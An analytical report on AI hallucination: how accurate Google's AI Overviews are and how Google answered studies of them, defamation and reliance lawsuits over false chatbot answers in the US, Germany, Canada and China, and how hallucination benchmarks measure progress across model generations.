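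Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, responded about two weeks after the launch in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. She wrote that Google had tested the feature on samples of typical searches and a portion of live traffic, and had deliberately tried to make it fail. Tests on typical searches were unlikely to include the question about rocks, which practically nobody had asked before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss that question seriously, so the feature had little to draw on besides the joke. Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fakes, including some showing dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

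Reid announced more than a dozen changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited the use of satire, and relied less on users' posts where they could mislead. It stopped showing Overviews for some searches where they had not been helpful and tightened the conditions for showing them on health searches. It already aimed not to show them for hard news. These measures changed when Overviews appear and which pages they use. They would do less to stop the model from misreading a good page, which Reid said had happened in a small number of cases.

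Reid offered two reassurances about Overviews, but neither included an error rate. She said Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with an Overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene content, not factual errors such as a wrong date. She also said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google had shown above its results for years. Without an accuracy figure for either, the comparison does not show how often Overviews were wrong.

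### What Oumi measured

Outsiders had little evidence about the accuracy of Overviews until April 2026, when the *New York Times* published an analysis it had requested from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using the questions in SimpleQA, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

| Result as the newspaper reported it | October 2025 | February 2026 |
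|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

Oumi's software took a screenshot of each Overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the Overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overview's answer with the one in SimpleQA. Oumi's model, HallOumi++, then checked every claim in the Overview against the linked passages.

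The second row of the table needs correcting. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, shows that this comparison covers only the 158 searches for which Oumi obtained usable Overviews and links in both rounds. The percentages are also shares of all 158 Overviews, not just the correct ones, for which they would be about 42% and 60%. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, the rise of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. These searches may not be typical of the rest, though.

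A larger set of Overviews supports the newspaper's broader conclusion. Of the 1,609 Overviews from February that Oumi could assess fully, 39% were correct and fully supported, and 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, so more than half of the correct answers lacked full support. This standard was strict, because a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a correct Overview. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

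Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so some of the unsupported facts may appear elsewhere on the linked pages. Gemini may also have learned some of them in training. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims against the full text of the cited pages and found support for 89.0%. The sources did not contain 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One Overview included the claim that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

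Even the 11.0% of claims without clear support may be too high, because the researchers did not read the social media posts and videos that some Overviews cited. If those sources had supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. The two studies also used different searches, so method alone may not explain the gap between their results.

Users have trouble checking even a correct answer when the cited sources support it poorly. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked the *New York Times*, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

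### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". According to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that its questions do not resemble what people search for, and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

The most serious objection is about the questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so they are harder than average. Maarten Sap, a language processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". The 9% error rate is therefore a poor estimate for all searches. It may be too high for common factual questions, but too low for the questions without one agreed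 answer that SimpleQA leaves out, such as many medical ones.

Wrong reference answers in the test probably matter less. Google prefers a corrected version that keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. That is a small difference in accuracy, but 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so Google's objection still has some merit.

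Grading by AI is a bigger problem for the findings on support than for those on accuracy, because deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgement than comparing a short answer with a known one. Oumi checked its graders by hand but mentions a sample of only 25 correct Overviews, on which its model made few mistakes. A later study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), tested an earlier, public version of HallOumi on 100 statements. The model found support for 54% of them, compared with 67% for people. If the newer version is also too strict, Oumi has overstated the share of unsupported claims.

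In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search. The company said AI Overviews were more accurate because they retrieve information before answering, but it did not say how accurate. Google could have answered its own main objection by publishing an accuracy figure for a sample of real searches.

Another problem, raised by The Decoder, is that the study did not compare Overviews with ordinary search results. The pages those results link to also contain mistakes, so a 9% error rate does not establish that Overviews leave people worse informed. The study's findings also describe only one moment. The same search can produce a correct Overview and then a wrong one seconds later, and Digital Today, summarising a report by Ars Technica, adds that accuracy can vary further if Google uses different models for different searches. Google has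 released newer Gemini models since February.

### Errors per hour

The most widely repeated figure from the study was an hourly count of wrong answers, which the *New York Times* put in the tens of millions and TechSpot at more than 57 million. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or roughly 570 million an hour, and 10% of that is 57 million. That count is right only if every search shows an Overview and Overviews are wrong as often in ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

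Estimates of how many searches show an AI Overview vary widely. Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of the searches it studied from March 2025. According to SQ Magazine, the tracking firm Semrush counted about 16% in November 2025, while its competitor BrightEdge counted about 48% three months later. These firms track different sets of search terms. By July 2026, two trackers roughly agreed, with Similarweb at 43% and Semrush at 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

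The table shows the number of wrong answers per hour at several of these error rates. The 9% rate is Oumi's result for February 2026. The two lower rates are assumptions about what ordinary searches might produce.

| Share of searches with an Overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| 43% | 22 million | 7 million | 2.5 million |
| 48% | 25 million | 8 million | 2.7 million |
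| 100% | 51 million | 17 million | 6 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, made a similar adjustment. He assumed that half of all searches show an Overview and estimated 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour.

Using the shares from July 2026 and Oumi's error rate, the estimate is tens of millions of errors an hour, less than half of TechSpot's figure. If only 1% of ordinary searches produce an error, the estimate falls below 3 million. The lowest estimate in the table is still a million an hour. Most of these errors are probably minor, such as giving the wrong opening year for a museum.

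### Health answers

A few of the errors could do much more harm. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information. When someone searched for the normal range for liver blood tests, the Overview listed numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. According to Storyboard18, a person with an abnormal result could wrongly conclude that it was healthy.

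Google removed the Overviews for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* reports that Google told the *Guardian* it does not comment on individual removals and works on "broad improvements" when Overviews lack context. Reworded versions of the searches still produced Overviews at first, but stopped doing so within hours. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that Google had removed Overviews only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. Reid had written in 2024 that Google does not simply fix searches one by one, but the only change outsiders could see in January was a fix to individual searches.

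A later *Guardian* investigation, Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that users saw no disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. According to the Irish Examiner's article of the same title, Google did not deny this finding, or that the disclaimers were below the Overview in a smaller, lighter font.

Google still often showed Overviews for health questions in September 2026. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors wrote the marking criteria, and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the Overviews. For 2,065 of them, the doctors had listed at least one false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews contained such a claim. One claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become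 toxic within days. Overviews did better in emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

The 22.2% covers only questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for all health searches. The questions were also long, averaging 44 words, and came from a test for chatbots. But the researchers reached much the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis on shorter questions.

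The audit found that omissions accounted for 89% of the points that Overviews lost for accuracy, more than false statements did. The liver-test numbers also misled people mainly because the Overview left out whom they applied to. A system that checks only whether a source supports each sentence would not catch such omissions.

After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they had only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches. In Agnoli and colleagues' larger audit, well-supported Overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and those without any links scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training, or may write the answer first and find links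 afterwards, but they could not test either explanation. If either is right, retrieval protects users less than Google's account implies.

Google has changed other parts of the feature since January. In June 2026, after a ruling by UK regulators, it agreed to make links to sources clearer and to let websites keep their content out of its AI search features (Maxwell, 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*). In August it began showing larger Overviews for some searches, which push the ordinary results further down the page (Schwartz, 2026, *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*). In October the "AI Overview" label was missing from some results on desktop, though it still appeared on phones (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*). Clearer links make answers easier to check, but without the label a reader may not realise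 that a model wrote the answer.

### Why Google accepted the errors

Google has never published an error rate that it considers acceptable, so its reasons for releasing AI Overviews have to be inferred from its statements and actions. Reid compared Overviews with featured snippets, an existing feature that also made mistakes. This standard was easier to meet than the "close to zero" that Amazon's Rohit Prasad set for Alexa.

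By the rule c/(1 + c), an Overview that is right 91% of the time is worth showing if a wrong answer does less than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. At the 85% accuracy that Oumi measured in October 2025, the limit drops to less than six times. Many searches about museums or musicians would pass that test, but a question about a drug dose might not. Google can show Overviews for some kinds of search and not others, whereas LaMDA would have had to reply to whatever a user typed, even if only to decline. A user who sees no Overview still has a page of links, so Google loses little by leaving one out of a single search.

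Abandoning AI Overviews would hurt Google more, because it could lose users to ChatGPT, the same risk that led it to launch Bard. Google also says that Overviews make people more satisfied with search, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that found no improvement in satisfaction. The experiment also found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

Overviews also fit Google's business better than a chatbot did in 2022, because they appear on a results page where Google already sells ads. Within weeks of the launch, the company said it was preparing to put ads in the Overviews themselves, according to Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*. *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that by October 2026 these included ads for certain pharmaceutical products. This weakened the worry that generated answers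 would displace search advertising, regardless of any change in their accuracy.

Google also bears little of the harm from an error that nobody notices. Its fine print tells users to double-check, but Chandler cites a Pew survey in which people clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. The advice about glue was obviously absurd and quickly embarrassed Google. A misleading range for a liver test is more dangerous, but the person reading it may never find out. In both cases Google announced or imposed restrictions after the errors became public, which suggests that publicity, as well as the danger to users, influenced its decisions. Courts could make unnoticed errors more expensive. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

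## Lawsuits over false statements, and Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Many false answers go unnoticed, but people have a strong reason to object when a model falsely accuses them of a crime. On 31 October 2025, Google announced that it was removing the language model Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Some people and companies have sued over similar false statements, with mixed results.

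### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

Developers can download Gemma and build it into their own products, unlike Gemini, the model behind Google's consumer assistant. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn raised a false story in which Gemma linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child rape and described her as his defender. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, called hallucinations a known issue and said he was not familiar with Blackburn's examples, according to the exchange her office published.

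The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Sundar Pichai about a second case. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma described an accusation from a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee senate. Nobody had made such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also gave links to supposed news articles about it, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn told Google to shut the model down "until you can control it".

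Google announced the removal within hours of the letter's publication (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). In an explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google said that AI Studio is a tool for developers and that users have to confirm they are developers. Google had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there, and said, "We never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still download Gemma or use it through an API.

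Google's distinction has some basis. A developer can add retrieval, filters and tests before customers see a model's answers, whereas someone typing a question into AI Studio got the answer directly. But removing Gemma from AI Studio did not change the model, so customers of an app built on it could still receive the same invented story unless the developer had prevented it.

Blackburn made this objection in a second letter on 21 November. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office, gives her account of Google's reply, which described hallucinations as inherent to all language models. She answered that Gemini did not produce a false accusation when given the same question, so Google already knew how to prevent one. Her comparison shows that Google's products differ, but not that the same safeguards would work in a model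 that runs on other people's computers. She also accused Google of bias against conservatives. Her letters give examples of false stories about conservatives but don't compare them with how often Gemma produces false stories about other people.

Google clearly withdrew Gemma from AI Studio because of hallucination, though a senator's public anger probably determined how quickly it acted. The withdrawal did Google little harm, because the developers it had made Gemma for kept their access.

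### How a false answer becomes a legal claim

In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them (communicated it to at least one other person), that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Courts may presume harm if the statement falsely accused the person of a serious crime. To prove fault, a private person usually has to show negligence, or a lack of reasonable care, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

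Fault is hard to apply to a language model's answers because nobody at the firm reads them before the user does. A claimant can argue that the firm was careless to release a model it knew would make mistakes, or that the firm ignored a complaint about a particular answer.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, used the first argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a separate lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the summary falsely said that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describe the court's three grounds.

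The first ground was that Riehl had not taken the answer as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

The second ground, fault, is the most relevant to release decisions. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. The court replied that this rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took". It also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying partly on an expert's unchallenged testimony that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce hallucination. By this reasoning, a firm may release a model it knows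 will make mistakes if it takes reasonable precautions.

Other courts do not have to follow a Georgia trial court's ruling, and Walters's case was unusually weak. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that a firm as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that a court would use to judge whether the firm took enough care.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, could block some claims before a court reaches these questions. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) summarises it as a shield against liability for comments, ads, pictures and videos on a company's platforms. The law protects a firm only from liability for information that someone else provided, and anyone who helped to create or develop the information counts as a provider. A firm whose model writes a new sentence seems to have helped create it,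 though the firm could reply that the model only rearranges other people's words at a user's request. That reply is stronger when an AI Overview repeats a false claim from a web page than when a model invents an accusation that appears nowhere else. The Georgia court could rule for OpenAI without settling the question.

### Other US lawsuits

The table lists four other American cases. The plaintiffs' allegations are still unproven in the three cases against Google.

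| Case | What the plaintiff says the AI stated | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | Starbuck dropped the suit in 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general had sued the company | A federal judge returned it to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A Delaware judge let it proceed in July 2026 |
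| Keene v. Google | He was serving a life sentence | A federal judge in Illinois let part of it proceed in September 2026 |

Unlike Walters, the solar contractor Wolf River can point to readers who apparently believed the false answer and acted on it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to think the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) considers the case much stronger because of these economic losses. The January ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that the deadline for moving it to federal court ran from a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, and that Google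 missed that deadline.

Meta settled Starbuck's suit and, as part of the settlement, took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. He sued Google in October 2025, nine days before it withdrew Gemma. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) alleges that Google's AI products had spread lies about him for nearly two years. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. A judge at this stage asks whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true, so her decision is not a finding that Google defamed him.

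Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says this appeared in the chatbot's replies. Adams would not rule out the claim before the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The chatbot's replies are weak evidence, since a model can generate a false account of its own programming as easily as a false biography.

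James Keene's case depends partly on what Google did after he complained. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his work as an FBI informant in prison. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Google attributed the claim that he had a life sentence to Wikipedia, although he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The model may have confused him with the prisoner he befriended, who was serving life. Keene alleges that false Overviews continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about the error. This matters because an error is harder for a firm to defend if it was warned and left the error in place.

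### German rulings on AI Overviews

A German court went further than the American ones and ordered Google to stop making specific false claims. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court ruled on Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview's answer was yes, and it described subscription traps. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

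The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement, reasoning that the software had answered in its own words, organised the material under its own headings and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google therefore could not use the legal protection for search engines that only link to other people's pages. The court added that people do not need Overviews to use the internet, which made the feature harder to defend than ordinary search.

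The publishers had reported the error on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar Overview. The court's order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Unlike an American claim for damages, this kind of order did not require the publishers to prove that Google was at fault. The ruling was not final, and Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that the company would appeal.

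Google did better in two other German cases. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a Frankfurt court refused in September 2025 to act against an Overview about a medical procedure because it was not false when read in full, though the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about Overviews that named cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin rulings, notes that the Berlin Overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them.

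The two courts applied different laws, but the comparison suggests that grounding has legal as well as practical value. An answer that stays within its sources looks more like search and less like the firm's own speech than one that adds unsupported claims.

### Customers who relied on a chatbot

The person who asked the question can also bring a claim over a false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, a customer had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

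The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given the customer false information and he had reasonably relied on it at a cost. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had given no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that a language model caused the error.

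A Chinese user lost a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given him false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment by itself. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care, including by warning users, and that the user had not shown any actual loss. The Air Canada customer, by contrast, had spent money on a ticket because of an answer about the airline's own prices.

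### How far disclaimers protect a firm

Disclaimers helped OpenAI because the only relevant reader had seen them, knew about hallucination and did not believe the answer. They would help less if that reader had been a customer who cancelled a contract because of the answer. A defamed person may also never have used the product, and so never have agreed to its warnings.

Google has nevertheless argued that disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that Google made this argument to a federal judge in Illinois in January, apparently in Keene's case. If so, the argument did not prevent part of his claim from going ahead. If Wolf River can prove that customers cancelled contracts because of an Overview, that would be direct evidence that some people believe Overviews.

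Google similarly told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that an author is responsible for a false statement even if readers can check it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if readers could correct it by reading the article. They also said an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A prominent warning may therefore help a firm defend itself in court but give people less reason to use its product.

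A disclaimer protects a firm most when the reader sees it next to the answer, has reason to doubt the answer and has not yet acted on it. A general warning in the terms of use protects the firm much less, especially after someone has reported a particular error.

### Whether liability has changed a release

Google, Amazon and Apple did not cite the risk of lawsuits when they explained the delays and withdrawals of their assistants. Google said it removed Gemma because users were confused. The removal came soon after Starbuck sued, so concern about liability is a plausible motive, but Blackburn's letter, sent only hours before the announcement, is enough to explain it.

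The damages claimed so far are small for a company of Google's size. If Google shows Overviews on 43% of its 5 trillion searches a year, $24 million comes to about a thousandth of a cent per Overview. A hundred such awards a year would add about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each one. Court orders could matter more, because a model may repeat a false claim in different words, and Google would have to find a reliable way to prevent that.

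Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that AI search products would become more cautious and stop naming businesses they could not clearly identify. Companies would then be restricting topics, not withdrawing the products. Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson told Connor, a journalist at Deutsche Welle, that the "vast majority" of Overviews were accurate. Google's move to larger Overviews in August also suggests that it was not retreating from the feature.

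The lawsuits may produce better evidence. As Starbuck's case proceeds, he can ask Google for internal documents about what it knew of the false statements and why it kept the products available.

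## How far hallucination rates have fallen

Google has published no figure to support its claim that most AI Overviews are accurate. The available evidence about assistants comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and studies of live products. The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers to some hard questions than the best models of 2025 did. But the improvement varies by firm, and one widely quoted measure can get worse even as wrong answers become rarer.

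### What each test counts

| Test | Task | Help the model gets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Recall specialist facts | None | Right answers minus wrong answers |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Recall short facts | Usually none | Share right, or a score that also counts abstentions |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a document | The document | Share of summaries with unsupported content |
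| FACTS | Recall facts, search the web, describe images and answer from a document | Depends on the part | Average score over the four parts |
| HalluHard | Answer a series of questions in a conversation | Web search in some runs | Share of claims without support |

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis, a software agent writes the questions from reliable documents and people review them. The model has to answer from what it learned in training. Even an assistant with web search needs this knowledge to choose the right search terms. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model asked about "MCP" should search for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. If it searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, it will find the wrong pages.

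SimpleQA, the test behind the Oumi study of AI Overviews, also measures recall, but its questions are more like trivia. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a 1,000-question version from researchers at Google that removes near-duplicates and questions with doubtful reference answers, and balances the topics.

Both versions can report an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right. If a is the share of all questions answered correctly and w the share answered wrongly, then

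F = 2a/(1 + a + w)

An extra guess raises a model's F-score (F) whenever its chance of being right is more than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.70 therefore gains from any guess that is more than 35% likely to be right. On AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 50%, so a developer aiming for a high F-score has less reason to teach its model to abstain than one aiming for a high AA-Omniscience score.

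Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, tests for intrinsic hallucination by asking each model to summarize a document using only the facts in it. Another model then checks whether the document supports the summary. The summarizing task is close to what Apple's notification software does. On Vectara's original set of short documents, the best models in 2025 made errors in about 1% of summaries. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, and several leading models had error rates above 10% on it. The rates were higher because the test was harder, so figures from the two sets do not form a trend.

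FACTS, a group of tests from Google DeepMind, covers more kinds of question. Its four parts test a model's recall, its use of a search tool, its answers about images, and its long answers based on a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four parts, so a strong result in one can hide a weak result in another.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. It starts from 950 questions, adds follow-ups, and requires the model to cite sources. Software then retrieves the sources and checks the model's claims against their full text. Conversations are harder than single questions because an early false claim becomes part of the text the model processes before its next reply. Even the best system in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a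 hallucination rate of about 30%. Some of its claims cited a real document that did not support them, an error that cannot be detected by checking only whether the link works.

### Why the same model can rank first and near the bottom

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, did very well on some of these tests and badly on others.

| Test | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | A comparison from the same period |
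|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% right | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 29.3% |
| FACTS | 68.8 overall, the highest score | GPT-5: 61.8 |
| AA-Omniscience | 88% hallucination rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 48% |
| Vectara's harder set | 13.6% of summaries with unsupported content | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 3.3% |

The tests reward different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro recalled many facts, so it did well on SimpleQA Verified. When it did not have an answer, it usually guessed instead of abstaining, which the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled fewer facts but was much more likely to abstain.

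Summarising a document requires little knowledge of its subject, but the model has to leave out anything the document does not support. A large model has more outside knowledge that it might add. Vectara has suggested that models trained to reason at length also draw inferences that go beyond the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, made fewer unsupported additions than the larger model in its family.

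Scores vary similarly across the parts of FACTS. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8 with search and 76.4 on recall, but 69.0 on answers from a supplied document and 46.1 on images. Some of the lost points came from incomplete answers, so the difference from 100 is not a hallucination rate. The search score is the most relevant to a firm building a search assistant, and the image score to one building a tool that answers questions about photographs.

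A firm should therefore choose the test whose tasks most resemble its product's. A trivia test would not have revealed that Alexa+ hallucinated speakers in customers' homes. None of the five tests measures whether an assistant sends a command to the right lamp.

### The trend on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience gives the clearest view of change over time because Artificial Analysis ran the test's first version, v1, on new models for almost a year. That version had 6,000 questions, and its main result, now called the net score, was the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions.

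When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, the best score on version 1 of the test was 44, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. The leading models had gone from giving about as many wrong answers as right ones to giving far more right ones.

OpenAI's improvement came largely from fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with both models at their maximum reasoning setting. Accuracy rose by four percentage points, so Astra had fewer questions to get wrong, and it guessed on a smaller share of them. Together, these changes cut the share of questions answered wrongly by about half, for any plausible starting accuracy.

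The pattern was different for Anthropic's models. The accuracy and wrong-answer share below for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. Fable's accuracy and hallucination rate come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Its figure in the last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly.

| Model on v1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
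|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | about 36% | 48% | about 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by half, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by about a quarter. Fable 5.1 failed to answer only half as many questions correctly, but it guessed on a larger share of those. Judged by hallucination rate alone, the newer model looks worse, though a user asking these questions would have received fewer false answers.

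Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 by either measure. It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so its net score did not change.

A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a program that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on v1 in April 2026 was 17%, from xAI's Grok 4.20. By September a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1%, but it was not near the top for accuracy or net score.

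In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable model to check answers in its tests, which affects comparisons over time. Most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, changed by less than a point. This is too little to explain a fall from 92% to 51%, though it could matter for gaps of a point or two.

The larger change came in October 2026 with v1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models have lower net scores on v1.1.

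That warning complicates the measurement of Google's progress. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on v1, whereas Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on v1.1, the lowest listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Easier questions cannot explain the difference, since Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the new version. Claude Fable 5.1 provides a rough check, with a rate of 72.6% on v1 and 70.0% on v1.1. One model cannot establish how every other model's score would change, but a drop of more than 80 points is much too large to attribute to the new questions.

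Three newer models led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These rankings do not show how often the models hallucinate, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up only 10% of the index and the hallucination rate another 5%. A model can rise in the ranking by getting better at programming while guessing as often as before. Neon scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, and made small gains in office work, visual reasoning and coding.

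### Two equal scores with very different errors

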